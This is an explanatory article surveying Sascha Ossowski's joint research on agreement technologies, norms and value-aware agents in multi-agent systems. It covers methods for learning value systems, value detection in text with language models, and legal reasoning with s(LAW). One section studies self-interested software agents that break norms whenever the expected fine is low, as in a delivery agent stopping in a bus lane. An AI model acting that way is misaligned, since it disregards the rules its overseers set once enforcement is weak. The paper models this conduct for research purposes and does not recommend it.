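# Sascha Ossowski on value-aware agents, norms and value alignment in multi-agent systems

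## From agreements between software agents to agents that reason about values

Sascha Ossowski is a professor of computer science at University Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid. He works on multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs interact, often acting for different people. He chaired the European research network on agreement technologies, the methods that let such programs reach and keep agreements acceptable to those they act for. He and his co-authors now argue that the programs should also represent human values explicitly and reason with them.

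Ossowski has set out his position on values almost entirely in joint work. Consorcio Madroño, a consortium of university libraries in the Madrid region, keeps a list of his publications. Every paper on values in that list has co-authors, and Andrés Holgado-Sánchez or Joaquín Arias is first author of most. The closest he comes to a general statement is *Autonomía basada en valores* (Billhardt, Fernández and colleagues, 2026), a Spanish book chapter for non-specialists that he co-wrote. The chapter expands a talk at an October 2025 event of the research foundation Funcas, according to the foundation's *Presentación* (2026). It discusses how to govern software agents and how to bring one traffic system into line with Spanish law, but takes no position on catastrophic risk from AI.

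### Agents, norms and decisions over time

If every household on a street plugs in an electric car at seven in the evening, the local grid comes under strain. If each car has a program that competes for electricity on its owner's behalf, the programs form a multi-agent system. Matteo Vasirani and Ossowski designed such a system in 2013, which Billhardt and colleagues describe. The substation announces how many cars are taking part, and each agent decides how many of its lottery tickets to play in the current time slot. The substation then divides the power according to the tickets played and tells each agent the value of its remaining tickets. Vasirani and Ossowski proved that, with complete information, self-interested agents arrive at an efficient division. The designer can also set the parameters to favour efficiency or fairness. In more realistic simulations, the agents learned the same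 division, provided there were suitable penalties.

Those penalties belong to a system of norms. A norm is a rule stating what agents must, may or must not do, often backed by a sanction. A parking fine, for example, makes blocking a driveway more expensive without making it impossible. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) treats norms this way, as rewards and punishments that make some courses of events more likely than others. Norms matter most in open systems, where the designer does not know in advance which programs will join or how they will behave, and can only shape the environment in which they interact.

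Much of the later work also needs a model of choices made step by step, called a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For someone driving to work, the state is the junction she has reached, the actions are the turns she can take, the probabilities cover the chance of a jam, and the reward might be minutes saved. The sequence of states and actions over the whole drive is a trajectory. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions many times and shifts towards those that bring more reward.

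Two variants reverse this process. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from observed drives which rewards the driver is pursuing. Preference-based reinforcement learning fits rewards to judgements about which of two drives is better. A known weakness of inverse reinforcement learning is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a commuter who always takes the coast road may like the view or may be avoiding a toll.

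### The five layers of agreement technologies

Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings first used the term "agreement technologies" in the early 2000s. Carles Sierra then made the idea more concrete in a Spanish research project, and the network that Ossowski chaired, with about 200 researchers from 25 European countries, developed it further. They all worked on the problem of openness, which arises when programs written by strangers interact on a network without the prior agreement about how parts will fit together that a single team would make.

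In *Agreement Computing*, Sierra, Botti and Ossowski proposed that independent programs generate their own agreements, which are explicit descriptions of how two programs will work together, before they start. Software can then check, while the programs run, whether each interaction satisfies the agreement. They compare this check with type-checking, by which a programming language rejects text where a procedure expects a number.

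The architecture has five layers, which a parcel service can illustrate. In a scheme that Jeremias Dötterl, Ossowski and others proposed in 2020, ordinary people carry parcels on their way home. When a courier is running late, their agent requests help from a coordinating agent, which finds another courier nearby, offers the job, and arranges a handover if both sides accept.

Agents first need to agree on semantics, such as whether "delivered" means that someone signed for a parcel or only that it was left at the door. Programs describe their concepts in formal vocabularies called ontologies. These are too large and too numerous for people to match by hand, so Sierra and colleagues suggest that agents may have to negotiate meanings as well as the terms of an agreement.

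The norms layer sets the conditions that any agreement, and the process leading to it, must satisfy. For example, a norm might forbid couriers from passing on a parcel without telling the sender. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a space of possible agreements in which norms shape the valid part. Organisations narrow that part further by giving agents roles and structure. In the parcel scheme, the coordinator makes the offers, so couriers do not approach one another directly.

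Agents then use argumentation and negotiation to choose one of the remaining possible agreements, such as a particular courier, street corner and fee. Sierra and colleagues regard negotiation as the only way to settle terms between programs that are black boxes to each other. An agent may still break an agreement it has signed if it stands to gain by doing so. Code that is open to inspection can carry a mathematical proof of how it will behave, but a service running on somebody else's computer offers no such proof. The fifth layer, trust and reputation, therefore records how agents have kept past agreements and helps others decide whether to deal with them again.

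None of the five layers is designed to check whether the chosen agreement is decent. The norms may rule out the worst agreements, but only those their writers foresaw.

### Lawful agreements that people may still reject

Billhardt and colleagues work through the example of a road junction for driverless cars. Each car's agent requests the squares of the junction it needs, at the times it needs them, and attaches a bid. The junction's manager collects bids for a short time, searches for the best set of compatible requests, confirms the winners and rejects the rest. Vasirani and Ossowski simulated this in 2012. Drivers who paid more waited less, as intended, but average delay was higher than under a first-come, first-served rule, and the gap grew with traffic.

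To reduce that cost they linked many junctions into a market. Each manager charges a minimum price p on each incoming road and updates it by the rule

new p = p + p × (z / s)

where s is the number of cars the junction can best handle from that road and z is the demand in excess of s. If a road can take 20 cars and 25 want to use it, the price rises by a quarter; if only 15 want to, it falls by a quarter. Drivers see the prices and choose their routes accordingly. On a simulated network resembling Madrid's main roads, average travel time came out lower than under first come, first served, and those who paid more still travelled faster. The comparison flatters the auction somewhat. Drivers under the first-come rule chose routes by their travel time on empty roads and had no prices to steer them away from congestion, so part of the gain probably comes from the price signal and would not require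 selling priority.

A group of engineers and lawyers, again including Ossowski, then examined whether such a system could legally operate in Spain. Their method has three phases. The engineers specify what the system does, but not how it does it. The lawyers then check each function against the law, and the two sides agree on changes to the system, the law, or both. They found that the law allows electronic sealed-bid auctions, and private profit under a public concession. It does not allow uncapped prices, because the administration has the power to set a maximum, or compulsory payment, because roads are public property and drivers must have a free option. To provide that option, the group proposed letting a car through without charge once it has waited for a set time.

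Billhardt and colleagues still see ethical questions after those repairs: the sale of access to a basic public service, responsibility for failures, private data, and priority for ambulances or disabled people's vehicles. Some of these are plainly legal questions too, so the list does not separate law from ethics as cleanly as the argument requires. The sale of access does separate them, because a driver who thinks public roads should treat everyone alike could object to the repaired system even though it breaks no rule.

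The authors use cases like this to make a general argument. People hand agents ever more abstract tasks and can supervise fewer of the resulting decisions. Even when agents follow the rules, their decisions may not respect the values of the people concerned. If a society wants agents' actions and their consequences to accord with its values (the value alignment problem), somebody has to bring those values into the design.

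The further step to agents that *represent* values is less well supported. Designers could instead consult the people affected and build their values in beforehand, as value sensitive design recommends. Billhardt and colleagues accept this as one route but prefer run-time reasoning because it is more flexible. They allow that one can question whether a driverless car should follow society's values directly, and say only that people are unlikely to accept a car that ignores those values altogether.

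Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues draw on two outside sources for the ethical requirement. One is computer scientist Virginia Dignum's idea of responsible autonomy, which holds that designers should build AI systems to take account of the moral consequences of their decisions in accountable, responsible and transparent ways. The other is a set of three principles from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley. In their paraphrase, machines should maximise the realisation of human preferences, know how those preferences are defined, and be able to learn them from human behaviour. But Russell's own second principle, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, is that the machine starts out *uncertain* about what people prefer. The paraphrase omits this uncertainty, which for Russell gives the machine a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

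### What makes an agent value-aware

Montes and colleagues call an agent value-aware when it explicitly represents the operational meaning of values and can use this to interpret the state of the system around it. "Operational" means specific enough to compute with. Their example is gender equality, which might mean equal pay and promotion for equal work in a workplace, and an even split of the chores at home. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) ranks value-aware agents above norm-aware and norm-unaware ones. A norm-unaware agent complies because something outside forces it to. A norm-aware agent can decide whether to obey, given its goals, the penalty and the chance of enforcement. A value-aware agent can also help write and revise norms by reasoning about the values each one supports.

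Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, gives a stricter definition, which requires a system to identify and understand a person's value system, abide by it, and use it to explain its own behaviour and that of others. Ossowski's papers generally use the weaker definition, an agent that represents values explicitly and can reason with and about them. Such an agent could represent its user's values accurately and still disregard them, so whether it behaves well has to be demonstrated separately.

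### Explicit values and the alternatives

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish explicit from implicit moral agents by whether one can express their behaviour in ethical terms. Implicit agents acquire acceptable behaviour by imitation or teaching. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, a machine learns what a person wants by playing a cooperative game with them. Learning from human feedback, the common way of adjusting language models, fits a reward to people's judgements of which output is better. Both methods can produce behaviour that people approve of, but neither generally yields an identifiable component for fairness or safety.

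Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mainly object that when an agent learns a single reward, nobody can explain its behaviour by the principles behind it. Suppose a navigation program has learned such a reward from thousands of approved routes. If it recommends the train, users cannot tell whether it did so because the train is better for the climate, cheaper or safer. With a separate reward for each value, which makes the model a multi-objective MDP, they can see which score determined the recommendation. A user who cares more about safety than the previous user can also change the weights without changing the scores.

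Both camps learn from data. The explicit methods in these papers also use inverse and preference-based reinforcement learning, but they learn a score for each named value and the weight each agent gives it. A reward labelled "sustainability" explains a choice only if the score matches what people mean by the word. The authors concede that psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt attribute most human moral judgement to fast intuition, with little conscious calculation of how options fit a person's values. The authors accept the simplification of modelling judgement as such a calculation because they see no other way to make values computable.

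Language models make that last claim harder to defend. Developers can now write values in ordinary prose and train a model on the text, without defining a formal score for any of them. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a prose description of how it wants its models to behave, in May 2024. In December 2024 it described deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model the text of safety specifications and trains it to reason about them before it answers. A current language model can discuss a decision in ethical terms, even in situations for which nobody has defined a score. The works on imitation and feedback that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues criticise date from 2016 to 2023, before either OpenAI publication.

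This seems to us a serious rival to the formal approach, at least for breadth.

The formal approach still has the advantage that anyone can inspect the scores and weights that produced a program's choice, whereas the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. But somebody must supply a usable score for every value in every new domain. The two approaches can also work together. In 2026, Eduardo de la Cruz, Marcelo Karanik and Ossowski published a paper on an architecture that uses language models to identify human values in text.

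## Representing and learning one agent's value system

A program that reasons about values needs numbers for both how well each option serves each value and how much each value matters to a particular person. In their 2026 article on single agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define the two separately and propose a way to learn both from data.

### From a value's name to a ranking

The definitions begin with a list of value labels. A label such as "fairness" can mean a balance of give and take in one setting and an equal division of work in another. An alignment function defines the label's meaning by giving every option a number for how far it promotes or demotes the value. The options might be routes, policies or outcomes, depending on the domain. A grounding is a set of these functions, one per label, and it gives each option a row of scores.

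An agent's value system is a ranking of the options based on those scores. It may contain ties, but any two options can be compared. A formula represents the ranking by combining each option's scores into one total. Different formulas can produce the same ranking, in which case they are called equivalent. A program learning somebody's value system therefore only needs to find a formula that ranks the options as that person would.

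In their example, a driver chooses between a short trip through a congested city centre and a slightly slower trip by motorway. The efficiency score is negative travel time and the sustainability score is negative fuel use, so scores nearer zero are better. The driver gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
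| 1, city centre | -1.8 | -2.0 | -5.6 |
| 2, motorway | -2.1 | -1.2 | -5.4 |

The motorway scores higher overall, although the driver cares more about efficiency and the city route is faster. The motorway's lead of 0.8 on sustainability outweighs its deficit of 0.3 on efficiency, even with efficiency weighted twice as heavily. A rule that compares routes on the most important value first, as some other models do, would have picked the city route. Under the weighted sum, the city route scores higher only if efficiency weighs more than about 2.67 times (0.8/0.3) as much as sustainability.

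That threshold depends on the units. Suppose one unit of time is ten minutes, so that the trips take 18 and 21 minutes. If someone converts the efficiency scores to minutes but leaves the weights at 2 and 1, the totals become -38 and -43.2, and the city route wins, even though neither the driver nor the roads have changed. The claim that efficiency matters twice as much to her has no definite meaning until we know how much time and how much fuel make one unit.

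### Learning the scores from graded comparisons

Choices made step by step are modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP) with one reward per value. A trajectory's alignment with a value is assumed to be the sum of that value's rewards along the way, and an agent's total is assumed to be a weighted sum of those alignments, with no negative weights. Under these assumptions, the program can merge the rewards at each step into a single weighted reward and use standard learning methods.

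The first task is to learn the reward for each value. Watching someone pursue the value as well as possible gives too little information. If a driver asked to save fuel always takes road a, we learn that a is better than b and c, but not whether b is better than c. We can learn this by comparing pairs of trajectories. But if we learn only that the city route is faster, we still don't know whether it scores 0.3 or 3 higher, and with weights of 2 and 1, the choice of route depends on that difference.

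The authors therefore ask for graded comparisons. For trajectories τ and τ′ and a value with alignment function A, the grade is

y = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′))

A grade of 0.5 means that the two serve the value equally well, and a grade near 1 means that τ serves it much better. Compared with the motorway, the city route gets about 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability. The grades come from the Bradley-Terry formula, which usually gives the probability that a judge prefers one item to another but here measures how much better one item is.

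A neural network initially assigns arbitrary rewards. Adding up the rewards along each of the two trajectories and putting the totals into the same formula gives a predicted grade. The loss is the average cross-entropy between predicted and given grades, a standard penalty that grows steeply when a confident prediction is wrong. Training adjusts the network in small steps to reduce this loss.

This provably works if the network can represent the true rewards, training reaches the lowest possible loss, and a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories in the data. Each learned total then differs from the true one by the same constant, which leaves the rankings unchanged. The proof covers only trajectories in the training data. But when the rewards are a weighted sum of p measured features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories can be enough to recover the rewards everywhere.

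People cannot be expected to produce such grades directly, so the authors suggest having them rate each trajectory on a scale from 1 to some maximum and putting the ratings into the formula. This brings back the problem of units. If people rate comfort out of five and efficiency out of ten, the efficiency scores will be stretched, and the weights learned afterwards will shrink to compensate. Anyone comparing weights across values would first have to show that a point on one scale is equivalent to a point on the other.

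### Learning the weights from behaviour

In the second step, the program takes the scores as given and looks for one agent's weights. It starts with a guess and calculates how often an agent with those weights would take each action in each state. It then compares these frequencies with the real agent's and adjusts the weights. For example, if the real driver's trips score better on comfort than the hypothetical driver's, the program raises the weight on comfort. It repeats this process until the frequencies match as closely as possible.

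This is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It is called "maximum-entropy" because it assumes no more regularity in the agent's behaviour than the rewards imply. Better actions are more probable, but every action has some probability.

### Two simulations

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both steps in two simulated worlds. One of them, Firefighters, simulates a high-rise fire with 1,200 states and seven actions, such as evacuating people, containing the fire or preparing equipment. Its values are professionalism, which means following good firefighting practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even under hard conditions. Evacuating people from a fire of intensity 3, in a building the firefighter knows poorly, scores 1.0 for proximity but 0.4 for professionalism.

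The professionalism formula in the accepted manuscript subtracts a further 0.1 if the firefighter knows the building *well*, which is the reverse of the rule described in the text. This does not affect the results, because the task was to recover whatever scores the simulation used, but it is a good example of how easy it is to make mistakes when writing a grounding by hand.

Roadworld uses part of Shanghai's road network. Its states are 714 road segments, and its values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Fuel use, discomfort and travel time on each segment depend on its length and type, and faster roads count as less comfortable.

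In both worlds, the researchers generated trajectories in which the agent moved at random with probability 0.8 at each step and otherwise took the action that best served one value. They calculated the grades from the true scores. They ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds. To test the learned functions, they drew 1,000 random pairs of trajectories and checked whether the learned and true functions ranked each pair the same way, treating differences of up to 0.04 as ties.

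| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Graded comparisons | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Trajectories they came from | 9,000 | 2,500 |
| Sets of true weights tested | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy with learned scores and true weights | 98.7% to 99.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy with learned scores and learned weights | 99.2% to 99.6% | 95.0% to 99.8% |

Roadworld's scores were easier to learn because each is one of the three features that the network receives. The network reproduced the scores less exactly in Firefighters, where rules depend on context, but the weights it learned there were still within 0.002 of the true ones.

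These figures come from favourable conditions. The second step is meant to work from observed behaviour, but the experiments used exact frequencies computed from the simulated agents' true policies (the rules by which they chose their actions). For a real driver, the frequencies would have to be estimated from however many trips had been recorded, and the experiments do not show how much this would reduce accuracy. The simulated agents also chose by weighted sums of value scores, exactly as the learning method assumes. The experiments therefore show that the algorithms can recover a value system of this form when one exists, but they provide no evidence that people have such value systems.

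### The same routes from different weights

One Roadworld agent gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The program learned weights of 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, respectively. Yet the learned policy chose the same routes as the true one from every starting point, except where routes were equally good, and the error in the frequencies was zero in all ten runs.

The paper attributes this to the correlation between values. Driving the same distance takes 12 units of fuel and 14.29 of time on a primary road, compared with 20 and 66.67 on a residential street. A driver who wants to save time will therefore tend to save fuel too, and we can't tell from her routes which of the two she cares about. Correlation may not be the whole explanation, since the weight on comfort was also off. There are only so many routes to a destination, so an agent who always takes the best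 one will behave the same under any weights that make the same route best.

The error is harmless for predicting this agent's routes on this network, but it matters for explaining behaviour by the principles behind it, which is the paper's reason for making values explicit. A program with the learned weights would wrongly report that the driver cares somewhat about sustainability. It would also make wrong predictions if the roads or cars changed. Between two equally comfortable routes, the true driver always takes the faster one, but the program would choose the slower one whenever the faster one burns more than about three extra units of fuel per unit of time saved. On random pairs of trajectories, which include many that no sensible driver would take, this agent already had the lowest accuracy in the experiment, at 95%.

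The argument about roads a, b and c suggests a remedy. The first step uses comparisons instead of the best behaviour, because the best behaviour gives too little information about the other options. The same problem arises when learning a person's weights. Asking this driver to choose between a fast route that uses more fuel and a slow one that uses less would immediately separate the influence of the two values.

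### Duties, trade-offs and other motives

The model is consequentialist, so it evaluates an option by how well it scores on each value, regardless of whether a duty forbids it. Many people judge differently. For example, a driver may refuse to pass a no-entry sign on an empty street simply because the sign forbids it. In this model, a norm only changes an option's consequences, for instance by adding the chance of a fine, so the driver's respect for the rule would look like fear of being caught. A designer could add a value called "obeying traffic law" and give it a very large weight. That would reproduce the behaviour in most situations, but the model would still treat the driver's reason as something that a large enough gain on other values could outweigh.

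The authors reply that they are modelling the results of moral judgement, not the process. They hypothesise that weighted scores can represent people's decisions precisely enough, even when people reach them through duty or intuition, and they plan to test this on real cases. This position is reasonable for a program that has to predict choices but weaker for one that has to explain them, because an accurate prediction can come with the wrong reason, as it did in Roadworld.

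Researchers disagree about whether values attach to norms themselves or to their outcomes, and their vocabulary hides part of the disagreement. In *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering* (2024), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues built a formal vocabulary that can express both positions. It has terms for agents, norms, values and outcomes, and for agents' statements about how these relate. They used it to describe three existing proposals: one in which norms are judged by their outcomes, one in which values are attached to the norms themselves, and one that arranges values in a hierarchy from abstract to concrete and is neutral between the two positions. Describing all three in one language makes them easier to compare, but does not help in choosing between them.

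Linear trade-offs are a separate assumption, which even a consequentialist could reject. With a weighted sum, enough of one value always makes up for a loss in another, provided both have some weight. Some people would not accept a risk to a child for any amount of comfort. Weighted sums also cannot represent some ordinary compromises. Suppose three routes score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on two values. If the weights add up to 1, one of the lopsided routes always totals at least 5 and the even route totals 4, so no choice of weights makes the even route the best. Yet a person who wants to avoid doing badly on either value would take it.

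Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strict. They could replace the weighted sum with a second neural network, but people could then no longer see how much each value counts, which is much of the reason for having explicit values. They prefer to let the weights vary with context, so that a driver might favour efficiency in general and sustainability in densely populated areas. In *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt outline a way to learn such systems from examples. Context-dependent weights would make the model more realistic, but within any one context the even route would still not be chosen.

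Karanik, Billhardt and colleagues (2024), in *On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making*, take another approach, which can handle that case. They start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, in which some values support each other and others conflict. Their model uses a fuzzy measure, which gives a weight to every group of values, and a group's weight need not equal the sum of its members' weights. A formula called the Choquet integral then combines the scores. With two values, it multiplies the lower score by the pair's weight, then adds the difference between the two scores multiplied by the weight of the higher-scoring value alone.

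Suppose each value alone has a weight of 0.2 and the pair has a weight of 1. The lopsided routes then total 0 × 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 2 and the even route totals 4 × 1 = 4, so the agent prefers the compromise. But every group of values needs a weight, and ten values form 1,023 groups, far too many for a person to weigh one by one. In this model, the agent therefore states only how important each value is, and Schwartz's theory determines how the values interact. Karanik and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. The example shows how the model works, but it is not evidence that people combine their values this way.

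The last major assumption is that values are an agent's main motive and that anything else only breaks ties. If a parent makes a detour every morning to drop a child at nursery, a program given only the route scores would infer that the parent cares little about efficiency. The authors accept that needs, goals and other motives matter, and suggest that their model could become one module in a broader model of human behaviour. They also count efficiency as a value, so the model includes some ordinary self-interest. Adding a value for every motive would improve the predictions, but the result would be a general model of preferences with no special connection to ethics.

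### Detecting values in text

All of this assumes that somebody has already decided which values are relevant. *Value Lens* (de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski, 2025) uses language models to find values in written descriptions, which could include descriptions of the actions open to an agent. One model drafts a specification of each value from papers on a theory of values, and experts then correct it. A second model identifies the values present in a text, and a third rates how strongly the text supports or opposes each of them.

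They tested the detection step on 7,600 short texts that people had labelled with Schwartz's nineteen values. They measured performance with micro F1, which combines the share of the program's labels that are correct with the share of the human labels that it finds. A perfect score is 1. *Value Lens* scored 0.328, while the best rival, a system trained specifically for the task, scored 0.390. *Value Lens* found 48% of the human labels, but only about a quarter of the labels it assigned were correct. Its scores for individual values ranged from 0.10 for personal security to 0.69 for care for nature. The method needs no labelled training examples, so in principle it can switch to another theory of values if it is given different papers.

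de la Cruz, Karanik and Ossowski (2026), in *Identifying and Understanding Human Values in Text*, made the expert check optional and ran the detection step with five openly available models. The scores fell between 0.322 and 0.341. They conclude that the design of the system matters more than the choice of model. The evidence for this is thin, because they did not test what happens when parts of the design are removed. Similar scores could also mean that the task is hard, or that the human labels are inconsistent. All five models date from 2025 and can run on a single graphics processor, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models could do.

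The third model's output is more useful for an agent choosing between actions, because an alignment function requires the degree to which an action promotes or demotes a value, not just whether the value is involved. Neither paper checks those ratings against human judgement, and de la Cruz and colleagues list this as future work. For now, the method can suggest value labels for people to review, but it cannot replace the graded comparisons from which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn a grounding.

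## Judging whether norms and behaviour serve values

An agent that reasons about values has to judge separately whether an action obeys a norm, whether the action serves a value, and whether the norm serves that value. Suppose a town bans daytime garden watering during a drought. A resident who runs a sprinkler all night obeys the ban but wastes water, while a neighbour who waters the tomatoes at noon with used bathwater breaks the ban without wasting any. Whether the ban itself saves water depends on how the whole town responds to it. Ossowski and his co-authors have studied all three questions, mostly in separate papers.

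### Agents that weigh the fine

The earliest of these papers deal with whether agents obey norms. *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents* (Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, 2010) models a self-interested agent that breaks a norm whenever it expects to gain by doing so. The agent starts with a Markov decision process (MDP) that ignores norms. For each norm it considers breaking, it makes a copy of the MDP in which the sanction has taken effect, for instance by removing some of its actions. A forbidden action has some probability of being detected. If it is detected, the agent moves into the copy, and otherwise it stays in the original. The agent then looks for the best policy in the combined MDP to determine which norms are worth breaking.

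*Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2016) developed this idea into a general framework. A normative MDP includes obligations, prohibitions, penalties and the probability that the enforcer notices a violation. The researchers compared self-interested agents with agents that always comply, and so measured how much an agent loses by following the norms.

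Suppose a delivery agent can stop in a bus lane, which is worth 5 to it, or use a legal bay further away, which is worth 3. If a camera records the van in the bus lane, the agent pays a fine of 10. With a detection probability of 0.3, the bus lane is worth 5 - 3 = 2 on average, so the agent uses the bay. With a probability of 0.1, the bus lane is worth 5 - 1 = 4 on average, so the agent breaks the norm. At 0.2, the two options are worth the same. The agent would make the same choices whether the lane kept buses moving for thousands of passengers or the mayor had reserved it for friends, so we can't judge from its choices whether the norm is good.

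Successful enforcement does not show that a norm serves a value. In *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement* (2014), Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi simulated agents who travelled along lanes and could not see one another. A norm set the direction of travel in each lane, and the enforcer paid for monitoring and for each sanction. With ten agents, fines covered these costs up to a detection probability of about 0.09, and profit peaked at 0.03. An enforcer who judged the norms by their revenue would choose this weak enforcement, even though the researchers warn that it may leave many agents getting in each other's way.

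### Reasoning with vague law

Many legal norms use terms that nobody has fully defined. *Modeling Administrative Discretion Using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Moreno-Rebato et al., 2022) describes s(LAW), a program that reasons with such terms. Its test case is admission to publicly funded secondary schools in the Madrid region. Applicants can qualify if they live near the school or have a parent who works near it, which normally means in the same school district. A pupil from another district may also qualify in a case of force majeure, an abnormal event outside anyone's control. The regulations do not list these cases in advance.

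In answer set programming, a programmer writes a problem as rules and a solver finds the consistent sets of conclusions. Two rules are enough to leave force majeure open:

```
force_majeure :- not n_force_majeure.
n_force_majeure :- not force_majeure.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", "not" means roughly "there is no proof that", and "n_" marks the opposite claim. Each claim holds if the other has no proof, so the rules allow two consistent sets of conclusions, one with force majeure and one without. Prolog, an older logic language, would produce only one set, so the programmer would have to choose an interpretation beforehand.

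The same method handles missing documents and discretion. A school may add its own admission criterion, as long as the criterion fits the purpose of the law and is not unlawful. For each permissible criterion, s(LAW) produces one answer in which the school applies it and another in which the school does not.

The solver works backwards from a question, such as whether a pupil may obtain a place, and uses only the rules relevant to it. These steps form a proof. Programmers attach a sentence pattern to each claim so that the program can print the proof, including any assumptions, as an indented explanation in ordinary language.

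Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) ran the program on six sample applicants. All of them came from non-bilingual schools and wanted to join a bilingual section, which requires an English certificate.

| Applicant | Relevant facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large family, sibling at the school, certificate | Place |
| 2 | Large family, sibling at the school, no certificate | No place |
| 3 | Large family, certificate, no sibling at the school, another district | Place only if force majeure holds |
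| 4 | Sibling at the school, no proof either way of income support or certificate | Place only if the applicant has both |
| 5 | Foreign pupil, at a school that favours foreign pupils | Place if the school applies its criterion |
| 6 | Member of an ethnic group that the school favours | No place, because the criterion is unlawful |

An official can also ask why somebody did *not* get a place. For applicant 4, the explanation shows that supplying the missing proof of income support could change the decision, which would help a family prepare an appeal.

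The program determines which applicants qualify, but it does not decide which of them are admitted. When a school has too many applicants, the real procedure ranks them by points, whereas this version of the program does not calculate points or count places. The paper leaves the points for later work.

The results for applicants 5 and 6 differ because of facts that people entered. One line of the program classifies favouring the ethnic group as racial discrimination, and no line does so for favouring foreign pupils. The program did not work out what counts as discrimination, but a lawyer who disagrees with the distinction can find the line and challenge it.

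Arias and colleagues say that most Spanish legal scholars reject fully automated decisions where officials have discretion. They therefore propose that s(LAW) check the fixed requirements and set out the lawful options, and that a person choose between them.

### School places in Madrid, Ceuta and Melilla

A program can apply an admission rule perfectly even when the rule is unfair. *Value awareness and process automation*, a short 2023 workshop text by Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues, examines the rules themselves. Spain's education law sets general admission criteria, and regional authorities develop the details. The paper compares Madrid's rules with those of Ceuta and Melilla, two Spanish cities on the North African coast. It treats the two sets of rules as political strategies that give different weights to values such as equality, fairness and non-segregation.

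They propose three uses for s(LAW). In the most modest, the program applies one set of rules to award places and advise parents on which school to name as their first choice. If applicants tied, it could choose the one who would make the distribution of pupils more equal. They admit that this leaves little room to serve the value, since the rules have already decided most cases.

The program could also compare two sets of rules. Given an alignment function for equality, it would work out which school each pupil would attend under each set and score the two distributions. The result may depend on how officials interpret vague terms. For example, one set of rules might produce more equality than the other if officials interpret force majeure narrowly, but less if they interpret it broadly. A school could use the same method to choose its own additional criteria.

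The most ambitious proposal is to generate the rules from the equality function. Legislators would supply a template, such as a list of criteria with the points left blank, and the program would fill in the points that lead to the most equal distribution. It might also set the ranges within which applicants receive each number of points.

The paper is presented as work in progress, and it contains no equality function and no results for either territory. Comparing the two sets of rules would also require data on where families live and which schools they want. Points for living near a school could mix rich and poor pupils in one city and separate them in another, so neither set of rules is likely to be more equal everywhere.

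### Selecting norms and revising them

Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra had already published a general method for finding value-aligned norms in 2022. According to *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues, 2024), the method scores how well each state of a society serves a value, then combines the scores over a course of events to find suitable norms. For instance, one could choose a tax rate by simulating the society under many rates and keeping the one that leads to the most equality.

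A designer can also score norms without a simulation by rating, for each value, how good it is to perform an act and how good it is to refrain from it. Requiring a good act then promotes the value, and prohibiting it demotes the value. A solver adds up these scores, weighted by the importance of each value, and picks the highest-scoring set of norms that do not conflict with or duplicate one another.

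The two methods can disagree. Someone who cares about affordable housing may rate charging a high rent as bad, so the second method, which rates acts, favours a rent cap. If landlords respond by selling their flats, a simulation that models this response could show that the cap makes housing harder to find. A simulation that scores only results may favour a norm that lets inspectors search homes at night for hoarded water. Rating the search itself would count against that norm if privacy is among the values.

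Both methods take people's values as given and adjust the norms to fit. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, propose adjusting values as well as norms. An organisation revises norms that conflict with its members' values, and members reflect on their values when they repeatedly fail to satisfy both those values and the norms. Reflection may change which value a person puts first, or make them aware of a preference they had not noticed. The system is in equilibrium when values and norms align.

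They distinguish several kinds of misalignment that call for different responses. When passengers ignore a strict mask rule, their behaviour departs from the norm. A vaccination requirement that outlasts the pandemic no longer serves the value behind it. Someone may also obey a norm that goes against their own values. Compliance rates don't reveal this last case, because people who accept a norm and people who fear the sanction both count as compliant. By that measure, the delivery agent that avoids the bus lane at a detection probability of 0.3 would be a success.

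Ajmeri and colleagues propose a research agenda but have not tested it. They want value reflection to preserve autonomy and pluralism, and they accept that disobedience can be desirable. The agenda's main weakness is that, under their definition, a society can reach equilibrium either because the organisation corrected a bad norm or because its members got used to the norm and stopped objecting.

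### When a good average is not enough

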